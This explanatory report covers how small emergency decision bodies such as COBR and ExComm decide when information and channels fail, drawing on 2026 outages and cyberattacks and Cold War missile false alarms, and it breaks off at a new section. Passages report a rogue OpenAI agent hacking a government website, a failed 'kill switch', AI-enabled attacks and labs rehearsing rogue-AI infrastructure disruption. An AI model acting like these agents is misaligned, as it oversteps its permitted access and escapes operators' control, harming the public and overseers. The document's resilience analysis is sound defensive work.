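# Keeping emergency decision bodies working when information and communications are degraded

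## What does a small emergency body need in order to decide?

An emergency decision body is a small group, usually of five to twenty people, with authority to take binding decisions for a government in a crisis. Governments set up such groups because a full cabinet or parliament is too large and slow for a situation that changes by the hour. The group normally relies on office technology: reports arrive by email, members meet in a room or on a video call, and staff send out the results. It struggles when that technology fails or carries false information. An AI incident, meaning a malfunction or misuse of an AI system that does serious harm, could create an emergency and also damage the means of responding to it.

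Three examples show the range:

- ExComm, the Executive Committee of the National Security Council, advised President Kennedy through the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.
- COBR, which takes its name from the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms in London, brings British ministers or officials together in the acute phase of a crisis.
- A pandemic cabinet runs a longer emergency. Boris Johnson's government had two such committees for COVID-19, one for strategy and one for operations.

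### Four steps

A small emergency body has to learn what is happening, assemble the right people, reach a valid decision and get that decision carried out.

COBR relies on a document called the Commonly Recognised Information Picture for the first step. Departments report on their own sectors, and a team in the secretariat merges the reports into one shared account. The UK government's *Amber Book* (2025), its manual for managing crises from the centre, gives an indicative timetable. Departments' second reports of the day are due five hours after the secretariat's opening meeting, the merged picture goes out at hour six, and ministers meet at hour seven, so even when everything works they discuss reports that are about two hours old.

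ExComm depended less on working communications to assemble than COBR does. Kennedy (1962), in *National Security Action Memorandum 196*, listed twelve regular members besides himself, all by office, and told them to meet every day at 10:00 a.m. in the Cabinet Room until further notice. A member who had lost every telephone line would still have known where to go and when. COBR has no fixed membership. The Cabinet Office chooses whom to invite according to the crisis and sends out a calling notice, and a minister who cannot come may, with the chair's consent, send a junior minister. This brings the right expertise into the room, but each meeting depends on a new message getting through, and unfamiliar attendees are common.

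A decision is valid when the people who made it had the power to make it and followed the rules. ExComm's authority came from the President, who chaired it. In Britain, collective responsibility binds every member of the government to what ministers agree at COBR. Some measures need a further legal act, such as emergency regulations. According to the appendices to the UK government's *Amber Book*, the department leading on the emergency drafts these regulations, and the Cabinet Office co-ordinates other departments' views through Cabinet or COBR. Other bodies set a quorum, the smallest number of members who must take part for a decision to be valid.

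Departments carry out the decisions made in COBR. The COBR secretariat writes down the agreed actions, often on a screen during the meeting, and issues them very soon afterwards. Each minister must then make sure their department acts, and the department's operations centre co-ordinates the work. The secretariat also takes minutes but does not circulate them, so the list of actions is the main written record departments work from, and an error in it would spread widely.

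### Three kinds of failure

Information and channels can fail in three ways. In an availability failure, information or a channel is missing, late or cut off. In an integrity failure, information arrives but is wrong, altered or out of date. In an authenticity failure, a message is not genuine or a person is not who they claim to be. Each can harm every step, as the invented examples below show.

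| Step | Availability failure | Integrity failure | Authenticity failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn what is happening | Hospitals' reports stop arriving | A faulty data feed presents last week's bed numbers as today's | A forged report in a ministry's name describes an outbreak that does not exist |
| Assemble the right people | The calling notice never reaches the health minister | An old contact list sends the notice to the minister's predecessor | An impostor joins the call with an imitation of the energy minister's voice |
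| Reach a valid decision | The line drops and leaves too few members for a quorum | Members approve two different drafts of the same order | A fake message reports an absent member's consent |
| Get it carried out | The order cannot reach a regional police force | An altered digit sends the police to the wrong bridge | A forged order cancels the real one |

On 26 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a messenger brought the US embassy in Moscow a long letter in which the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, hinted at a way out. The letter arrived at 4:43 p.m. Moscow time (Khrushchev, 1962, *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy*). The embassy had to translate it before sending it in a cable marked 7 p.m., and Washington did not have the whole text until that evening. The letter was genuine and the embassy sent it in full, but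 it came late, when a delay of hours mattered.

Late information can cause an integrity failure without anyone noticing. Navy planes were watching the waters around Cuba, but their latest information took hours to reach Kennedy and ExComm, according to the timeline *Cuban Missile Crisis* by JFK: The Last Speech. The delay made the new reports an availability problem and created an integrity problem for anyone who took the older picture to be current.

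None of the three kinds covers a message that is prompt, intact and genuine but hard to interpret. The State Department's *Cuban Missile Crisis*, a short official history, says that Kennedy and Khrushchev struggled throughout to understand each other's intentions despite the flurry of messages between them, and perhaps because of it. The two governments later set up the direct link known as the Hotline. A better channel removes delay and some doubt about who sent a message, but the reader must still judge what the sender means.

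### Why silence is often easier to handle than a false report

People notice silence, at least when they expect to hear something. The COBR timetable sets a time for each department's report, so officials can see when one is missing and ring the department or send someone across the street.

Fallback plans also treat loss of contact as the signal to switch channels. A PACE plan ranks a group's channels as primary, alternate, contingency and emergency, with rules for moving between them. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency's *Continuity Guidance Circular* (2018, updated 2024) describes users working down the list "until contact can be established". A convincing fake provides contact, so nobody moves down the list and the group keeps using the channel that carries the false material.

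Silence and false reports also do different kinds of damage. Silence delays the group, which may have to decide with less information than it would like, but the group knows what it lacks and can choose a cautious course. A plausible false report leads it to decide confidently on wrong information. The resulting orders are genuine, since the proper members approved them and the proper officials sent them, so no check on the orders themselves will catch the mistake.

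A sensor that reports only when it detects something is silent both when all is well and when it is broken, so engineers often have such equipment send a regular signal to show that it still works. An attacker can exploit the same weakness by blocking only the bad news. Leaders who do not answer may be dead, or they may be safe but cut off by a damaged cable, and a plan for succession or devolution (the planned transfer of authority when its holders cannot act) has to cope with both. Crude false data may do little more harm than silence, because a figure that makes no sense prompts someone to query it.

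### Two traditions of planning

Continuity of government means advance arrangements that keep a lawful government able to act after a catastrophe. Cold War planners mainly had in mind a nuclear attack, which could kill the leadership and destroy its offices in minutes. They therefore arranged for spare buildings and equipment, copies of essential records, and people with the legal power to take over. FEMA describes the purpose as preserving the statutory and constitutional authority of elected officials. The UK government keeps two plans, one for when the main crisis site is out of use and another for emergencies that threaten the government's decision-making authority. Continuity planning is better at keeping people, facilities and records available than at ensuring that the records are correct. FEMA warns of corrupted data and advises backups and strict access controls, but a backup also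 copies any errors that nobody has caught.

Nuclear command, control and communications consists of the people, sensors and links through which a state's leaders receive nuclear warning and send nuclear orders. Its designers had to ensure that a real order would get through within minutes, perhaps during an attack on the network itself, and that a false or unauthorised one would never produce a launch. Crews therefore check orders against secret codes issued in advance. Civilian bodies can borrow much of this, but not all. Nuclear orders pass between a few trained people in short, fixed formats. A group handling a pandemic or a failing power grid hears from hospitals, companies and local officials it may never have dealt with, on questions nobody drafted in advance.

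### Channels that fail together

Both traditions depend on having a second way to communicate, which helps only if it does not fail along with the first. An out-of-band channel shares no equipment, accounts or supplier with the channel in doubt. If a group suspects its email has been compromised, a video call through the same supplier and log-in is no safeguard, because whoever controls the accounts may control the call too. Calling a number given at the foot of the suspect email is no better, because the number came through the channel in doubt, even though the telephone itself may be secure. A radio, or a landline with numbers from a printed list, comes much closer to meeting this definition.

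A common-cause failure is one fault that disables several supposedly separate systems at once. Suppose two channels are each out of order 1% of the time. If they fail independently, both are down together 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. If instead a tenth of each channel's downtime comes from a fault in something they share, such as a power supply, both are down about 0.11% of the time, or about nine and a half hours a year, which is roughly 11 times as long.

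FEMA advises placing an alternate site far enough from the main one that the same event is unlikely to hit both, and running main and backup transmission lines through different places. Distance helps protect against fire and flood, but not against a faulty software update that reaches both sites at the same time or a stolen password that opens the systems at each.

### The price of checking

Every check against false messages delays or blocks some true ones. Letting a false message through is a false acceptance, and blocking a true one is a false rejection. Making a given check stricter reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections.

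When the Soviet Union broadcast Khrushchev's offer to settle the Cuban missile crisis on 28 October 1962, Kennedy had to weigh replying quickly against waiting for confirmation. In *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev*, Kennedy (1962) wrote that he was answering at once "even though the official text has not yet reached me" because it was important to move promptly, and added that events had been close to becoming unmanageable. Waiting for the official text would have guarded against a mistake in the broadcast version, but it would also have left more hours in which something could go wrong. The risk he took was fairly small, since the Soviet government would have quickly denied a false broadcast in its name. The White House handed his reply to the Soviet embassy, released it publicly and cabled it to Moscow, so that the Soviet side could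 compare copies.

A little arithmetic shows what the right strictness depends on. Let *f* be the share of incoming messages that are false, *a* the share of false messages that the check accepts, and *r* the share of true ones that it rejects. If acting on a false message costs *A* and losing a true one costs *R*, the average cost per message is

*f* × *a* × *A* + (1 − *f*) × *r* × *R*

Suppose that a stricter check cuts *a* from 10% to 1% but raises *r* from 1% to 5%. When one message in a hundred is false, the change prevents 0.0009*A* of expected harm per message and adds 0.0396*R*, so it is worthwhile only if acting on a fake is more than 44 times as bad as losing a true message. When one in five is false, that threshold drops to about 1.8. These numbers are invented, but two conclusions don't depend on them. Messages of different kinds need different checks, since a forged order to shut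 down a power grid does far more harm than a forged invitation to a meeting. A setting that suits a quiet week will also be too lax during a flood of fakes, when the group cannot know *f* and an attacker can raise it. The attacker may even want the group to tighten its checks, if that would lock out the group's own members.

A check slows the true messages that pass as well as the ones that fail, and the formula leaves out the harm from this delay.

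Better evidence can reduce the risk of both accepting a false message and rejecting a true one, which a stricter threshold cannot do. Suppose a group asks over three channels whether a message is genuine and goes with the majority, and each channel is wrong 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 0.7% of the time, for true and false messages alike. Asking three times takes longer, however, and if all three channels run through one supplier, a single fault there can make all three answers wrong, so the error rate may be back near 5%.

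## How could an AI incident cut off or mislead such a body?

An AI incident could cut off or mislead an emergency decision body in five ways: an attack on government networks, the loss of commercial services that officials share with the public, unreliable data feeds, a flood of synthetic media (audio, video, images or text that AI makes or alters), or late notice from the company whose system is at fault. No publicly known AI incident has yet disabled a national crisis body. But in 2026 British officials blamed AI for attacks on government systems in Britain and Australia, and that November ordinary technical faults cut off services of the kind a crisis body needs.

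### Attacks on government networks

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays Britain's state pension and most of its working-age benefits, detected an attack on its systems on the night of 26 November 2026. The department makes about 2.5 million payments a day, worth £1.3 billion, according to London Loves Business' *DWP restores Universal Credit platform after cyber attack*. In August 2026, 8.4 million people were receiving its Universal Credit benefit.

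The Department for Work and Pensions closed some of its online services itself. Its notice the next morning, *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services* (2026), mentions only a "cyber incident" and calls the closure a precaution. On Saturday the department confirmed that someone had deliberately tried to gain unauthorised access, according to The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026). It had therefore closed the services more than a day before it confirmed that the incident was deliberate.

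Recovery took much longer than the closure. Universal Credit's online platform returned on Wednesday 2 December, according to CNA's *UK pensions department says online platform for key benefit service back online*. The state pension and child maintenance platforms followed about a week after the attack, according to LBC's *State pensions and child maintenance back online after cyber attack on DWP*. Even then, people making new Universal Credit claims had to prove their identity by telephone or at a Jobcentre. Regular payments continued throughout. The Department for Work and Pensions said that restoring services too quickly could create a much bigger risk for its customers.

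The department's public notices concern services for claimants and do not mention any break in its contact with ministers. But a department that suspected its internal email was compromised would have the same reason to shut it down. A crisis team would then lose that department's reports for days, while COBR works to a timetable of hours. The department would be accepting a definite loss of availability to avoid a possible loss of integrity. That is often the better choice, but the crisis team has to plan for its own side shutting down channels.

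The public evidence that AI played a part in the cyberattack on the British government is weaker than the headlines suggest. The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that the speed and nature of the activity indicated an attack using AI tools. Later in the same answer, he said the government was "confirming" it (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*). Downing Street said only that the speed and nature of the attack suggested AI tools. The government has not named a suspect or the agency that made the assessment, and has not explained whether AI helped human hackers or ran the attack itself. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) cautions against treating the assessment as a completed forensic finding. Speed is weak evidence by itself, because attackers used fast automated scripts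 long before they had AI models, though the government may hold better evidence that it has not published.

The claim does fit a wider pattern. On 24 November the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber security agency, published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), a blog post on attacks that use AI agents, meaning AI models that carry out a series of steps with software tools. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers had adopted software that security testers built to probe their clients' defences. The agents worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. However, they exploited old weaknesses and gave typical attackers no capability that they could not already have had. They were also noisy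 and so easy to detect, although the agency warned that later tools might be stealthier. It thought standard security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

Martin gives no count of these attacks, and the NCSC's annual figures don't provide one because they stop at 31 August. In the year to that date, the agency received 1,831 reports of attacks, of which 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. Some of the rise since September may also reflect how easily defenders notice noisy attacks.

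A government network can also fail while staff are repairing it. The internal network that the US National Security Agency (NSA) uses for classified information worked only intermittently from 17 November. *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) reported three days of disruption after patches to PHP, a common programming language. The NSA called this "temporary degradation" and said that its critical functions still worked. *NSA Net, agency's classified internal network, faces unspecified disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) reported that managers staggered staff arrivals because tens of thousands of people signing in together would have overloaded the network. Everyone also logs on at once in an emergency, to find out what is happening.

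President Trump was travelling in Asia at the time, but officials told CNN that other secure systems could still carry urgent intelligence to him (IBTimes UK, *From FAA Flight Halts to NSA Net*, 2026). Administration officials found no sign of an attack. Senator Mark Warner suggested that AI might have played a less direct role, because it now finds flaws in so many systems so quickly that organisations feel pressure to patch them all at once, which strains systems not built for that pace (ABC News, *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down*, 2026). On the second day, it was still unknown whether AI had found the flaw that prompted the NSA's patch (Matishak, *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*, 2026).

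An AI-enabled attack on a crisis body's own channels is still conjecture. The NCSC thinks AI-powered malware is highly likely to feature in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028, but that forecast is about services such as power and water. An AI discovery that weakened a common encryption method would be a different kind of threat, because it would expose every network that relied on the method.

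### Losing services that everyone shares

Most officials use the same commercial email and meeting software as the rest of the economy. On 12 November 2026 Microsoft 365 failed worldwide. Users had trouble with email in Exchange Online and Outlook, and with calls and meetings in Teams. Some messages arrived late, and full recovery took more than 24 hours.

IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026) reports Microsoft's preliminary explanation. In July, engineers introduced a software defect into the company's networking gateway servers, and nobody noticed it until traffic conditions exposed it. About 14% of server capacity was already out of use for an unrelated reason when a routine switch of Teams traffic increased the load on the gateway. As servers stopped responding, the system sent their traffic to the remaining ones, which then failed in turn. At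 the worst point, more than 80% of the gateway servers were unresponsive. Microsoft said that neither a cyberattack nor AI agents caused the failure.

Such failures spread because the remaining servers take on the traffic of the missing ones. If 14% of servers are missing and total traffic stays the same, each remaining server carries about 16% more than usual. If 80% are missing, each carries five times its usual load. Redirecting traffic is sensible when a few machines break, but it can spread the failure once the remaining machines have no spare capacity.

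Email and video calls failed together, so an emergency body whose PACE plan had Outlook as the primary channel and Teams as the alternate would have lost both for a day. Members would also have been unable to look up the remaining channels if the only copy of the plan was in someone's inbox. None of the published accounts describes a government crisis team that lost contact during the outage, so the effect on one is an inference from what other users experienced.

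AI companies take seriously enough to rehearse it the possibility that an AI incident could cause a similar loss, either on purpose or as a side effect of an agent pursuing some other goal. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, relaying a report by Axios, says that Anthropic, OpenAI and others have worked through scenarios in which a rogue AI disrupts telecommunications, finance, power or water. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company did not treat the scenarios as inevitable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned of a swarm of AI-driven machines taking over the internet within months. The people giving these warnings know the technology unusually well but also have commercial interests in how governments respond to it, and their warnings are not evidence that such an attack has occurred.

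### Unreliable data feeds

The closest recent example of a bad data feed comes from air traffic control. At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on 13 November, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide. Its telecommunications network was receiving about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, which overloaded older equipment and interrupted the data that controllers use to track aircraft and talk to pilots. Military Aerospace's *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* reports instability at 17 of the 22 centres that manage traffic between airports. Departures resumed at 8:15 p.m.

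Nearly 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the ground stop was ordered. Controllers brought them down safely using the radar feeds and radio frequencies that still worked, and the FAA let critical military, police and emergency flights continue. The agency counted about 12,462 cancellations that day but cautioned that the ground stop did not directly cause all of them.

Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the stop was a precaution because controllers were receiving unreliable information. Inconsistencies in the data then helped the FAA trace the trouble to two likely sources, a radar facility in Texas and a radio site in Arkansas where a contractor had been installing a new router. The contractor blocked traffic from both sites, and technicians switched off a broadcasting function on about 60 similar routers.

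This case was easier than one an emergency body might face, for two reasons. Controllers could see that something was wrong because the data broke up and was inconsistent. Believable false figures would not have shown these signs. Controllers could also safely keep aircraft on the ground, whereas a disease would keep spreading while a pandemic cabinet checked infection figures it doubted.

No public case shows an AI incident feeding false data to a national crisis body, but it could happen without an attacker. If staff used an AI system to merge departments' reports into one account for ministers, a mistake in the merged version would reach everyone in the room at once, and each department would have seen only its own correct report. An AI agent with permission to edit a database could do similar damage by changing records while doing another task.

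### Floods of synthetic media

Impostors have already used AI to imitate individual officials. A flood of fakes is a different problem because it can do harm even if nobody believes any of them.

Suppose a secretariat has six people checking incoming messages, and each check takes five minutes. Together they can check 72 messages an hour, which is enough if 50 genuine messages arrive each hour. If someone adds 200 fakes an hour, the staff can check only 72 of 250 messages, or about 29%. Unless they can tell which ones to open first, they will reach only the same share of the genuine messages, and after three hours about 107 of those will still be waiting. Even if the staff spot every fake they open, the body has suffered an availability failure. These figures are invented, but the attacker has a real advantage because AI can produce another fake with almost no effort, while each check still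 takes five minutes of someone's time.

Genuine demand can overload a fallback channel in a similar way. While its online services were down, the DWP asked people to telephone only if their problem was urgent and moved extra staff to the phone lines. An attacker could exploit this by shutting down the main channel and then flooding the fallback.

After the DWP attack, the department warned customers that scammers might take advantage of the disruption, though the public record does not show a flood of fake messages. The department also reminded customers that it never asks for personal or financial information by text or email. Such a rule is useful because it lets people reject a whole class of messages without judging how convincing each one looks. A crisis secretariat could adopt a similar rule, such as refusing to act on any order that arrives by email alone.

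A flood of synthetic media that overwhelms a national crisis body is still conjecture. It is more plausible than scenarios that depend on an AI system seizing control of infrastructure, because someone could cause it by directing existing tools at a small office at a bad moment.

### Late notice from the company at fault

An emergency body may lack a vital fact because only people at a company know it. For example, an AI developer may be the only organisation able to see that its own agent is behind an intrusion, while the targeted government may see only unexplained activity on one of its websites.

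In a 2026 intrusion in Australia, a rogue OpenAI agent hacked a government website and accessed private data, according to Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* reports that the Australian government has said it knows of no access to personal medical records and has no evidence of a wider compromise. The article gives no dates for the intrusion, its discovery or any notice to the Australian government, so it doesn't show how long any delay lasted. Narayan thought it likely, if not inevitable, that someone or something would breach Britain's own defences too.

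The company's warning to the government can be delayed at several points. The company must notice what its agent has done and work out that it reached a government, which may be hard if the agent visited thousands of sites. Lawyers and executives must agree to tell someone, and the message must reach an official who understands it and can alert the crisis team. A message sent to a general enquiries address could go unread for days while the company believes it has done its duty.

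The British government plans to shorten part of this chain through its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require organisations within its scope to report serious cyber incidents within 24 hours and would extend that scope to data centres and managed IT providers. Ministers also plan to require a review of whether the rules should cover government services. A time limit helps only once a company knows about an incident, and Microsoft's defect existed for about four months before anyone at the company found it. Burnham has called for an international agreement under which AI developers would be open about risks and report incidents quickly, according to Vanguard (2026), but no such agreement exists yet.

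Early reports are less complete, because a company that must report within a day will often know that something happened but not how far it went. The DWP notified the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, the day after it detected the attack, when it had no evidence that it had lost customers' data. A crisis body should want notice that early, provided it treats the first report as an alert and expects corrections.

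### Acting before anyone knows the cause

The Microsoft outage and the ground stop began within about a day of each other. Over the next few days JPMorgan Chase had trouble processing transactions, a systems failure delayed United Airlines flights, the NSA's network faltered and Apple reported outages. A leader watching this could reasonably have suspected a coordinated attack. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said on 17 November that officials had no evidence of hostile activity and that the failures had separate causes. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, attributed them to many organisations upgrading their systems around the same time.

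Those explanations came after the important decisions. The FAA stopped flights on Friday afternoon. The next day its administrator, Bryan Bedford, said there was "zero evidence" that AI or anything nefarious was involved, while investigators were still looking for the defective equipment. His statement was a good reason to doubt that AI was the cause, but it could not rule AI out before investigators had found the root cause. The FAA had already ended the ground stop without needing to know the cause.

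It could do so because stopping departures made sense under every explanation then available. Whether the cause was a faulty router, a hostile state or a runaway AI agent, controllers would have had unreliable data and needed fewer aircraft in the sky. Knowing the cause is worth waiting for only if it would change the next step. When an emergency body has to choose before it has the facts, it can look for a step that is sound under each likely cause and that it can undo later.

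The cause matters more once the immediate danger has passed. Unlike a broken router, an attacker may respond to the repair and follow staff to their backup channel. An AI agent may carry on after its operator has lost interest or control. Its developer might be able to stop it, so the body should contact the developer while the investigation is under way. The body should not depend on this working, since Tom's Hardware mentions a case in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent.

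Acting early causes disruption, and the people affected may later ask whether it was necessary. Thousands of travellers missed flights because of a network fault, and benefit claimants lost online services for days, although the DWP has found no evidence of data loss. Closing the online services may have prevented such a loss or may have been unnecessary, and there is not enough published information to tell which.

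Officials need stronger evidence to assign blame than to take a precaution. In the DWP case, they described a cyber incident on Friday, a deliberate attack on Saturday and an AI-enabled attack on Monday, without a finished investigation to support the last description. A department that closes a website on a suspicion can reopen it within days, but a government would find it much harder to undo the mistake of accusing a foreign state, or ordering a company to shut down an AI model, because an attack had looked too fast for human hackers.

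## How can the body tell whether its warning data are true?

An emergency decision body can seldom observe an event directly, so it has to check warnings against other evidence. This helps only if that evidence would still be right when the warning was wrong. Military warning centres have made such checks for decades with only minutes to spare. Four of their false alarms, two in the United States, one in the Soviet Union and one in Russia, show how people came to doubt what was on their screens.

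### Two kinds of sensor

American missile warning relies on dual phenomenology, the rule that two sensors working on different physical principles must agree before officers treat an attack as real. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a Senate investigation, describes how this worked at the time. Infrared satellites detected the heat of a burning rocket motor soon after launch. Ground radars then tracked the missile, within minutes if a submarine had fired it and several minutes later if it came from a Soviet silo, about half an hour's flight away. The two kinds of sensor are prone to different errors. A natural source of heat can look like a rocket motor to a satellite, but it does not cross a radar's field of view as a missile would. In October 1979 an old rocket body falling out of orbit looked like a submarine-launched missile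 on radar, but it had no burning motor for a satellite to detect.

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian centre inside a mountain in Colorado, combined the data and sent the results to three other command posts. These were the Pentagon's, its alternate in Maryland, and the Nebraska headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. The satellites and the newest submarine-warning radars also sent data directly to all four posts, so officers outside NORAD could compare its processed figures with the sensors' own reports.

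Duty officers handled most alarms themselves. In 1979 they held 78 conferences about possible threats to North America, in addition to 1,544 routine ones. Only four alarms between the start of 1979 and the middle of 1980 led to a Threat Assessment Conference, which brought in senior figures such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. No alarm had ever led to the final stage, a Missile Attack Conference with the President.

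### November 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979, test data simulating a mass Soviet attack entered NORAD's live warning computers. The National Security Archive puts the number of missiles on the screens at 1,400. The attack appeared at all four command posts, so it did not look like a local glitch (Wright 2015, *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*). But all four posts got the false picture from NORAD's computers, so their agreement was no better evidence of an attack than a single display would have been.

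Defense Secretary Harold Brown described the next few minutes in a memorandum to President Carter, which the White House aide William Odom forwarded with a covering note (Odom, 1979, *NORAD False Alarm*). NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false and began alerting others. Within a minute, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed that the direct sensor feeds did not match NORAD's display, which showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. The radars had detected no missiles and the satellites no launches. Both kinds of sensor were working normally, so the lack of detections was evidence against an attack.

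The conference judged the attack spurious less than six minutes after the first alarm, by Brown's account. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from the appearance of the test data to NORAD's assessment that no attack was under way. By then, at least ten fighters had taken off, and the President's emergency command aircraft had taken off without the President, according to Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*.

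Newspapers blamed someone for loading a training tape, but NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote to the head of the Air Force that four months of tests had not reproduced the exact fault, and that the cause might be human error, computer error or both. The Air Force could remove the hazard without knowing the cause. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), an investigation by Congress's audit office, the GAO, reports that the Air Force built a separate test site for $16 million so that nobody would have to run tests on the live system.

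### June 1980: zeros that became twos

At 2:26 a.m. Eastern time on 3 June 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine missiles heading for the United States. The number soon jumped to 200. Staff called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. Within two minutes of the first display, bomber crews had orders to go to their aircraft and start the engines. The screen cleared, then showed 2,020 missiles of another type.

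The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown's second explanation to Carter, reports that twelve minutes after the first false display, the Pentagon's screen showed 200 submarine missiles and soon afterwards 220 intercontinental ones, all of which had supposedly already landed. NORAD's screens showed no missiles throughout because they received their data by another route.

Hart and Goldwater give three reasons why officers distrusted the displays:

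- None of the sensors had detected a missile.
- The numbers did not follow the sequence that a real launch would produce.
- Different command posts had different numbers.

The sensors settled the matter, and the other two clues told officers early on that something was wrong with the display.

The Pentagon's duty officer then convened a Threat Assessment Conference to make sure that everyone knew there was no threat, but under the procedures a conference at that level also triggered protective measures. As a result, the Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared for take-off, and it left the ground after NORAD had confirmed that there was no attack.

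Investigators traced the fault to a cheap integrated circuit in the equipment that prepared NORAD's outgoing messages. To prove the lines were open, NORAD constantly sent the other posts a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The faulty circuit replaced some zeros with twos at random. NORAD had no display of what it was sending, so its staff could not see the error. The same equipment had produced false numbers for six seconds on 28 May, and technicians were still investigating when the larger alarm came. The fault returned on 6 June while NORAD was trying to reproduce it. A software change meant to catch the error failed, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

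Robert Gates, who later became Defense Secretary, wrote that Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was warned in a 3 a.m. call of about 250 Soviet missiles and asked for confirmation before ringing the President. A second call raised the number to 2,200. A third, a minute before he meant to ring Carter, told him that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) dates this to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The hour fits June much better, since Forden puts the start of the November alarm shortly before 9 a.m., but Gates blamed exercise tapes, which were part of the November incident.

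### September 1983: only five missiles

Shortly after midnight Moscow time on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's new satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the bunker that monitored the satellites. About 120 officers and technicians were working below him, according to the Sun Journal, and many looked to him for direction.

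Petrov doubted the alarm because he had learned to expect a massive first strike, and five missiles could do little to prevent retaliation. He also distrusted the satellites, which had become operational only the year before. As Physics Today's *nuclear false alarm* explains, the ground radars were more reliable but would have picked up real missiles only some minutes later. They showed no missiles, which settled the question, but only after Petrov had made his judgement.

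The satellites watched the edge of the Earth, where a rising missile would stand out against black space. That night the sun, a satellite and the American missile fields lined up so that high clouds reflected sunlight strongly towards the satellite's sensor. The Soviet Union later put warning satellites into a second kind of orbit, apparently to see the same fields from another angle.

Petrov's account comes largely from interviews he gave afterwards, whereas the American record includes memoranda from the same month as the events. His test was also weaker than the radar. It assumed that the United States would attack as he expected, so it would have classed a real attack that began with a few missiles as a false alarm. Such a test can also accept false data. The November 1979 data followed a convincing pattern because someone had designed them to, and a forger can do the same.

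### January 1995: a second source that answered a different question

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from Norway's coast to study the northern lights. Its path looked to Russian radar crews like that of an American submarine missile sent to blind their radars with a high-altitude nuclear explosion. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had, for the first time, activated his nuclear briefcase, which links the Russian president to his military advisers.

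Here radar raised the alarm, and satellites reassured Russia's leaders. At the time, Russia's satellites watched the American land-based missile fields round the clock, and Forden infers that Yeltsin's display must have shown no massive attack from those fields. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000) also credits the satellites. Neither account cites a Russian record of what Yeltsin saw, so the evidence is thinner than for the American cases.

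The satellites were monitoring missile fields thousands of miles away, so they could not identify the rocket. They could show only that the large strike expected to follow a blinding shot had not begun. That was enough for the decision Yeltsin faced, though it would not have been enough to decide whether to warn a city under the rocket's path. The scientists' side had issued a notification before the launch that could have identified the rocket, but it did not prevent the alarm.

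### What a second alarm is worth

The value of a second source can be worked out with some simple probabilities. Take an event that is truly happening on one occasion in 1,000 when someone checks for it. A data feed detects it 95% of the time and gives a false alarm 1% of the time. If *p* is the prior probability of the event, *d* the detection rate and *q* the false alarm rate, the probability that an alarm is true is

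*p* × *d* ÷ (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *q*)

When two independent feeds both give the alarm, *d* becomes 0.95 × 0.95 and *q* becomes 0.01 × 0.01. The table applies this to a million occasions, and the event is real on 1,000 of them. In the last row, a shared fault sets off both feeds on 0.5% of occasions.

| Evidence | True alarms | False alarms | Chance that the event is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feed gives an alarm | 950 | 9,990 | About 9% |
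| Two independent feeds do | 903 | 100 | About 90% |
| Two feeds with a shared fault do | 903 | 5,094 | About 15% |

A single alarm from a feed that seems 95% accurate is probably false, because the event is so rare that false alarms outnumber real ones by more than ten to one. A second, independent alarm makes a real event much more likely. A fault shared by both feeds removes most of that gain, even if it occurs only once in 200 occasions, because two independent feeds would both be wrong by chance only once in 10,000.

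A third feed that shares nothing with the other two is more useful than any number of extra feeds that do. If the two linked feeds have raised the probability to 15%, an alarm from an equally accurate independent feed raises it to about 94%, while silence from that feed lowers it to under 1%.

A real emergency body will not know these rates, least of all for an event that has never happened. An AI incident may also cause several faults at once, and an attacker can forge two reports that agree. The calculation is still useful for setting priorities. Staff should find out what the feeds have in common before asking how accurate each one is.

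### Data that go missing without an alarm

Nuclear crews had to reject false signals. Civilian bodies also receive incomplete figures, which can look normal.

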